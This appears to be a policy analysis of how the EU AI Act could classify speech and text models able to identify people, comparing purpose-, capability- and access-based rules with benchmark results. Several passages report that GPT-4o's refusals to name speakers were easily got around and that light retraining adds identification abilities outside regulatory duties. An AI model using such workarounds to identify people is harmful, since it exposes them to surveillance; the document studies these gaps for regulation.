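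Identifying people from their prose probably falls outside the biometric rules, even when that is the system's stated purpose. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics as characteristics of movements, gestures and motor skills, which would include typing rhythm but not a fondness for certain words. The Commission's example doesn't fully settle the matter because it concerns tone rather than authorship. One could still argue that a person's habits of wording are behavioural characteristics, and that an embedding of their prose results from technical processing of those habits.

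Accuracy doesn't affect how a system is classified. Lermen and colleagues' system matched forum accounts to named people with few errors, yet a company could sell one like it without entering the biometric categories. A much less accurate tool for matching voices would be high-risk. Similarly, a system intended to recognise speakers from their recorded voices falls under the biometric rules, but one that recognises them from a transcript of the same recording probably doesn't.

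The biometric rules also don't cover traits inferred from text. Article 5 bans inferring someone's religion or political opinions from biometric data, but not from their forum posts. The workplace ban on inferring emotions doesn't mention biometric data, so someone could read it as covering emotions inferred from employees' emails. But the Commission discusses it as a ban on emotion recognition systems, which use biometric data by definition.

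Some text-based systems are high-risk because of where authorities or employers would use them. Annex III's migration entry covers systems for identifying people in border control, whether or not they use biometric data. Another entry covers profiling people in criminal investigations. An employer's tool for finding out who wrote an anonymous complaint might fall under the employment entry, which includes monitoring workers' behaviour. But no entry covers a service that identifies anonymous reviewers for any paying customer. The GDPR's general rules also apply to posts by an identifiable person.

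## Whether risk should be classified by capability

Under the EU AI Act's intended-purpose test, a transcription model's risk class doesn't depend on whether someone could use it to identify speakers. Capability-based classification would assign the risk class before the model went on sale, based on how well testers could identify people with it.

### Purposes change, but abilities stay

The main argument for classifying risk by capability is that a model's abilities are in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets those abilities, whatever purpose the developer documented. If risk is classified by intended purpose, a provider can also take a product out of a high-risk class by rewriting its advertising, without changing what a probe can find in the embeddings.

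Having the developer test the model once would save effort too, since thousands of customers would otherwise have to test it separately, often without access to the embeddings. A rule about the model could also protect people from private users, whom the Act doesn't cover.

Some American courts already give weight to a company's ability to identify people by voice. He and colleagues describe two cases under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal court found it plausible that the company could recognise repeat customers by their voices at its drive-throughs. In *Delgado v. Meta* (2024), another court let a claim proceed because Meta appeared able to match users' voices to a profile, even if it had never identified the plaintiff. The courts ruled only that the claims were plausible, not that the companies had broken the law. They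 had no measurements of the ability and instead inferred it from patents, company acquisitions and a privacy notice.

European lawmakers considered a limited form of classification by capability in 2022. Biometric Update's *Proposed AI Act amendments would add biometric data to ‘high-risk’ criteria* reports that Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, wanted assessments of new risks to consider what systems could do beyond their intended purpose. These assessments would have guided decisions about which uses to add to the high-risk list, but would not have classified individual systems by capability. The same proposal required a high-risk system to have a specific purpose, which would have excluded general-purpose AI.

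### Capability rules in the AI Act

One part of the Act does classify by capability. It gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, if the models pose "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class, regardless of its provider's intended purpose, if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

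The European Commission bases its own decisions on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, its training data and its types of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users and the tools a model can use. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must report within two weeks any model that passes the threshold, but may argue that it lacks the capabilities the threshold is supposed to indicate.

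In practice, the threshold measures computation rather than ability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The threshold, which dates from 2023, also becomes outdated quickly. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

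The ability to identify people has little effect on this classification. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a model could recognise every speaker it heard without coming close to that. Most transcription models aren't covered at all. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ operations, ten times the amount that normally indicates a general-purpose model. The model still doesn't count as general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently.

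Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code always requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Identifying people is not on this list, but providers must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that these include risks to fundamental rights. A provider could therefore treat mass identification by voice as a systemic risk.

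Privacy advocates objected to this approach while the code was still a draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized the third draft for making privacy and discrimination optional risks, although the Act's recitals name both. It attributed this to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. On that reading, an ability that small and old models share could hardly qualify, however much harm it caused.

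In 2025, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but none for identifying people. OpenAI instead covers speaker identification in its system cards, as a question of how a product should behave.

A capability rule would also need people to run the tests. On 2 August 2026, the EU gained powers to demand access to advanced models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

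### Lessons from the voice benchmarks

A test of a model's ability to identify people, like a test of an anonymiser, measures only what one attacker managed to do. It can show that a model is above a capability threshold but can't prove that it is below one. A regulator who accepts a finding of "not capable" should therefore give it an expiry date.

Better attacks can also change how systems rank by the protection they offer. If a regulator had approved the anonymiser B4 in 2024 and rejected B3, B3 would now offer better protection than B4.

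A little extra training can move a model past a capability threshold. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, learned to infer age and region this way. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so changes this small don't trigger those duties.

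A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of input. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 200 hours of speech, with 25 embeddings per second and three passes through the data, would then take

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 200 × 3,600 × 25) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations

For a model originally trained with 10²³ operations, the one-third limit is more than 30,000 times as high. Someone who published the retrained weights without stating a new high-risk purpose would probably not become a provider under the purpose test either.

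Developers can also overrate their own safeguards. Faulty data from the team behind the anonymiser T10-2 made it look much safer than it was. OpenAI's score for GPT-4o's refusals to name speakers did not show how easily outsiders would get around them. The developers need not have acted in bad faith in either case, since they have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once a safeguard appears to work. A capability rule would make this worse by rewarding weak tests, which would keep products out of a costly class. Outside checks are difficult too, because companies often don't release their safety tests, as He and colleagues point out.

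### What a test would have to specify

"Can identify speakers" is too vague to be a legal category. The benchmarks suggest that a test should specify at least five conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Newer attacks recover more from the same speech | Best published method, with 100 hours of labelled speech for extra training |
| Access | A probe may reveal what a model refuses to state | Finished answers for a closed service; weights for an open model |
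| Reference recordings | Without them, a model can name only people it learned about in training | None, then one minute per person from another microphone |
| Number of utterances | Five may expose someone whom one doesn't | One, then five |
| Candidate pool | Success falls as the crowd grows | 1,000 people, with the true speaker missing from half the searches |

Changing any of these could put the same model in a different class. For example, He and colleagues tested GPT-4o without reference recordings, so their results would determine its class only under the first setting in the third row.

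The regulator would also have to choose a threshold that means something to the public. One way is to convert the equal error rate (EER) into a crowd size. If the EER is e and each of N people is equally likely to be the speaker, a single match is more likely right than wrong when

(1 − e) > (N − 1) × e, or N < 1/e

At an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, a single match is more likely right than wrong in any crowd smaller than 20. The crowd must be smaller than 4 at an EER of 25% and smaller than 100 at 1%. A law could state its threshold as a crowd size, for instance by covering any model that can usually pick one person out of 50 from a single utterance. For larger crowds, testers would need to measure true and false matches at a stricter setting, because the EER describes a model's errors at only one setting.

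The test also needs enough speakers to include people who are unusually easy to identify. If one person in 100 has a highly recognisable voice, a test with 40 randomly chosen speakers has a 67% chance of including no such person (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). It takes about 300 speakers to reduce that chance to 5%.

Classifying risk by capability would require a separate threshold for each trait, such as age or health, along with the score expected from guessing and a check that the words alone don't reveal the trait. Otherwise a model could be classified as high-risk because of a badly balanced dataset.

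### Too many models

A threshold low enough to catch unintended identification would cover nearly every speech encoder, including Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. If all such models were high-risk, the class would be little help to regulators deciding where to look, and a company that makes captions for deaf viewers would face the same costs as one that sells surveillance software. Developers might also be unable to get their models out of the class. Adversarial training has hidden speakers' identities from one classifier but left new speakers identifiable, and He and colleagues warn that developers may find it technically infeasible to remove identifying information from a large trained model.

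It is also unclear how much danger these encoders add. Restricting a transcription model wouldn't stop someone who has recordings of both an anonymous caller and a suspect. That person can download a speaker-verification network, which is built to compare voices and will probably do better than a probe on the transcription model.

Supporters of capability rules can answer both points by counting only what a model adds to tools that anyone can already get. That would clear most transcription models when the attacker already has the audio. The rules would still cover a model that can name people without a reference recording, as GPT-4o could. They would also cover a service that sends embeddings to outsiders who never receive the recording, because those outsiders could not otherwise identify the speaker. This is a better test than raw accuracy, though the result would change whenever someone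 released a better free tool.

### The same ability in different hands

The harm also depends on how people use the capability, which a rule based on capability alone would ignore. Comparing voices can label the speakers in a meeting transcript or expose an employee who complained anonymously. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also consider purpose when they address simpler classifications. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that sorting people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, but it may be if the aim is to evaluate or predict something about them.

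The Act's new ban on tools that create intimate images without consent suggests a compromise, because it takes account of a tool's purpose as well as foreseeable, reproducible misuse and the provider's safeguards. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for identification. GPT-4o's naming of public figures was reproducible, and it was foreseeable once outsiders had published their results. The rule would not apply to voice identification through a service that returned only transcripts, because its users would have no voice data to exploit. Deciding which safeguards were adequate would be harder. The amendment's recitals mention refusal training as one possible measure, but it did not reliably stop GPT-4o from naming speakers. Regulators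 would still need a test of the safeguards against a capable attacker.

A milder option is to impose lighter duties for what a system can do than for what it is intended to do. Providers of general-purpose models must already tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. The law could also require them to report a standard measurement of how well a model identifies speakers and infers traits, without classifying the model as high-risk. The clinic's supplier would then know what its encoder could reveal. Lawmakers would have to extend the duty to transcription models, which are often not general-purpose, and to open-source models, whose providers don't always have to supply this documentation.

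### An assistant that has to tell voices apart

Recognising voices can also protect people. If someone tells a shared home assistant about a worrying medical test, the assistant should not reveal it when another member of the household asks later. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, call this *interactional privacy* and test it with 7,107 examples in English and Chinese. In a typical dialogue, one synthetic voice reveals a secret and gives an instruction about confidentiality. Then either the same voice or a different one asks about the secret. There are three levels of difficulty:

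1. The user tells the model not to share the secret with anyone, and it must refuse every later request.
2. The user asks to keep the secret "between us", and the model must share it only with that user.
3. The user gives no instruction, and the model must work out from the content that the information is private.

At the second and third levels, refusing the secret's owner counts as an error, so a model that always refuses would score about 50%, the same as one that guesses. The table shows accuracy in English. For the last row, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash text with each speaker correctly labeled.

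| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Kimi-Audio after extra training | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled text | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |

As released, the open models did no better than guessing when the right answer depended on who was asking. Kimi-Audio improved greatly after one pass through a training set that included about 4,000 hours of such dialogues. A rule based on capability would probably pass the original model and rate the trained version as the most dangerous, even though it kept secrets best, because only the trained version had learned to connect a voice with a person's earlier words.

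A stricter rule would also weaken protection where voices are similar. In tests where the second user's voice resembled the first user's, the retrained model's accuracy at level 2 fell by 6.4 percentage points in English. Siblings who share an assistant may well sound alike, so the assistant would need to be better at recognising speakers.

Synthetic voices and invented secrets may make the test unrealistic. If the researchers paired speakers at random, about half the pairs were a man and a woman, whom a model could tell apart without recognising individuals. But the results were similar on 586 recordings by 18 volunteers. On these, the retrained model scored 87.7% at level 2 and 80.3% at level 3 in English.

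Wang, Liu and colleagues report figures that suggest voice processing is a greater barrier than common sense, although they conclude the opposite. With labelled text, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only three points lower at level 3 than at level 2, so it could usually work out what was private. With audio, it scored 22 points lower than with labelled text at level 2 and 30 points lower at level 3. Misheard words are unlikely to explain much of this, since it answered 97% of ordinary questions about another speaker's remarks correctly. Its main difficulty seems to have been working out who was speaking or using that information.

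This suggests a reply to the objection. The language model may not need the voice, because a small separate component could compare voices and attach a label such as "speaker 2" to each transcript. The researchers reject external voice checks because they either require everyone to register in advance or separate the users' histories completely, which would make a shared assistant less useful. Those are good reasons against a check that blocks access, but a component that only labels speakers could leave the decision to the language model.

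Real labels would sometimes be wrong. If 5% were, and each wrong label turned a right answer into a wrong one and the reverse, accuracy at level 2 would be

0.95 × 88.4% + 0.05 × 11.6% ≈ 84.6%

That is about the same as the retrained audio model. The labelling component would still have to store something about each voice to recognise a user hours later, so the assistant as a whole could still identify people. But it wouldn't need anyone's name, and the language model would receive no audio, so it couldn't infer age or health from the sound of a voice.

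### Judging access instead

He and colleagues propose a general version of this idea. They start from the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder introduced to computer security in 1975. Under this principle, each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its job. A program for reading documents, for example, doesn't need the microphone. Similarly, a language model in a speech system should receive the sound only if it needs it. If a transcript is enough, as it probably is for booking an appointment, engineers should use a cascade.

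Even a pronunciation tutor, which needs the sound, may not need information that identifies the learner. He et al. suggest giving the language model only part of the audio information in such cases. Some speech tokenisers, which convert sound into discrete codes, put most of the information about words in the first layer of codes and other details in later layers. An assistant could use the first layer for spoken commands and add the others only for tasks such as counting the speakers. Developers have reportedly already done something similar with images, blurring faces in photographs before GPT-4's vision model received them.

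An access rule is easier to audit than a capability test. An auditor can check which components receive the audio, how long the company keeps it and who can read the embeddings, without guessing how good next year's attacks will be. If a component receives only text, no future attack on that component can recover the voice.

He and colleagues consider the objection that training models to refuse harmful requests would be simpler. They reply that users can still get around refusals easily, and their tests of GPT-4o support this. They also consider the objection that audio shouldn't receive special treatment because images and text carry similar risks. They answer that developers can separate words from a voice more easily than they can separate the useful parts of a picture from the private ones, and that people can switch off a camera but can't withhold their voices when they talk to a machine.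 The first part of this answer is convincing for transcripts but weaker for the finer controls, because codes that mainly carry words can still reveal the speaker.

The approach also has drawbacks. A cascade responds more slowly than an end-to-end model and discards tone that could help an assistant notice distress or sarcasm. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically measured how much end-to-end models improve most practical applications, so it is hard to judge when the extra access is worthwhile. Anonymising the sound before it reaches the language model might be a compromise, but when Kuzmin and colleagues tried this in a dialogue model, its replies got worse.

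Least privilege also does not block some ways of identifying people. A transcript can identify the speaker, and the component that transcribes the recording still needs access to it. The operator can later restore any access that was removed, so a regulator would need to audit the system repeatedly or require the operator to report changes.

### One encoder in three products

Suppose an encoder is trained only for transcription, but a probe can usually pick the right speaker out of 20 from its embeddings. Its developer publishes the weights. A second company uses the encoder in a service that returns only text, and a third builds it into a general voice assistant whose language model receives the embeddings.

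| Product | By purpose | By capability | By access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Not high-risk if the documents describe only transcription | Able to identify speakers | No limit on what users can read inside the model |
| Text-only service | Not high-risk | Able if the tester examines the encoder; limited to clues in the words if the tester receives only the text | Low for customers; high for the operator |
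| Voice assistant | Depends on whether the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses | Able to identify speakers, perhaps more easily because users can simply ask | High for the language model; justified only if its tasks need the voice |

The text-only service shows why a capability rule has to state what it applies to. If the rule applies to models, the service is in the same class as the open weights, though its customers can't read the embeddings. If it applies to finished products, the service passes, but an employee of the operator could still train a probe on stored embeddings. An access rule addresses that risk more directly by requiring the operator to delete recordings and embeddings once the transcript is finished.

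The three approaches would encourage different changes to the voice assistant. Under the purpose test, the company could leave the high-risk class by rewriting its documents, without changing the product. Under a capability rule, it would have to reduce how much identifying information the encoder retains about speakers. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and it could make the assistant worse at keeping one user's secrets from another. Under least privilege, the company could send the language model transcripts with speaker labels for most tasks, and include audio only when a user's request needed it, such as help with pronunciation.

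Access rules are least effective for the open weights, because the developer cannot control how the encoder is used once it is downloaded, and users supply their own recordings. The purpose test would cover anyone who sold a tool for identifying anonymous callers, but not private use. Only a capability rule could require the developer to measure this risk before releasing the weights. Even then, restricting the release would be worthwhile only if the encoder let people do something that free speaker-recognition software did not.
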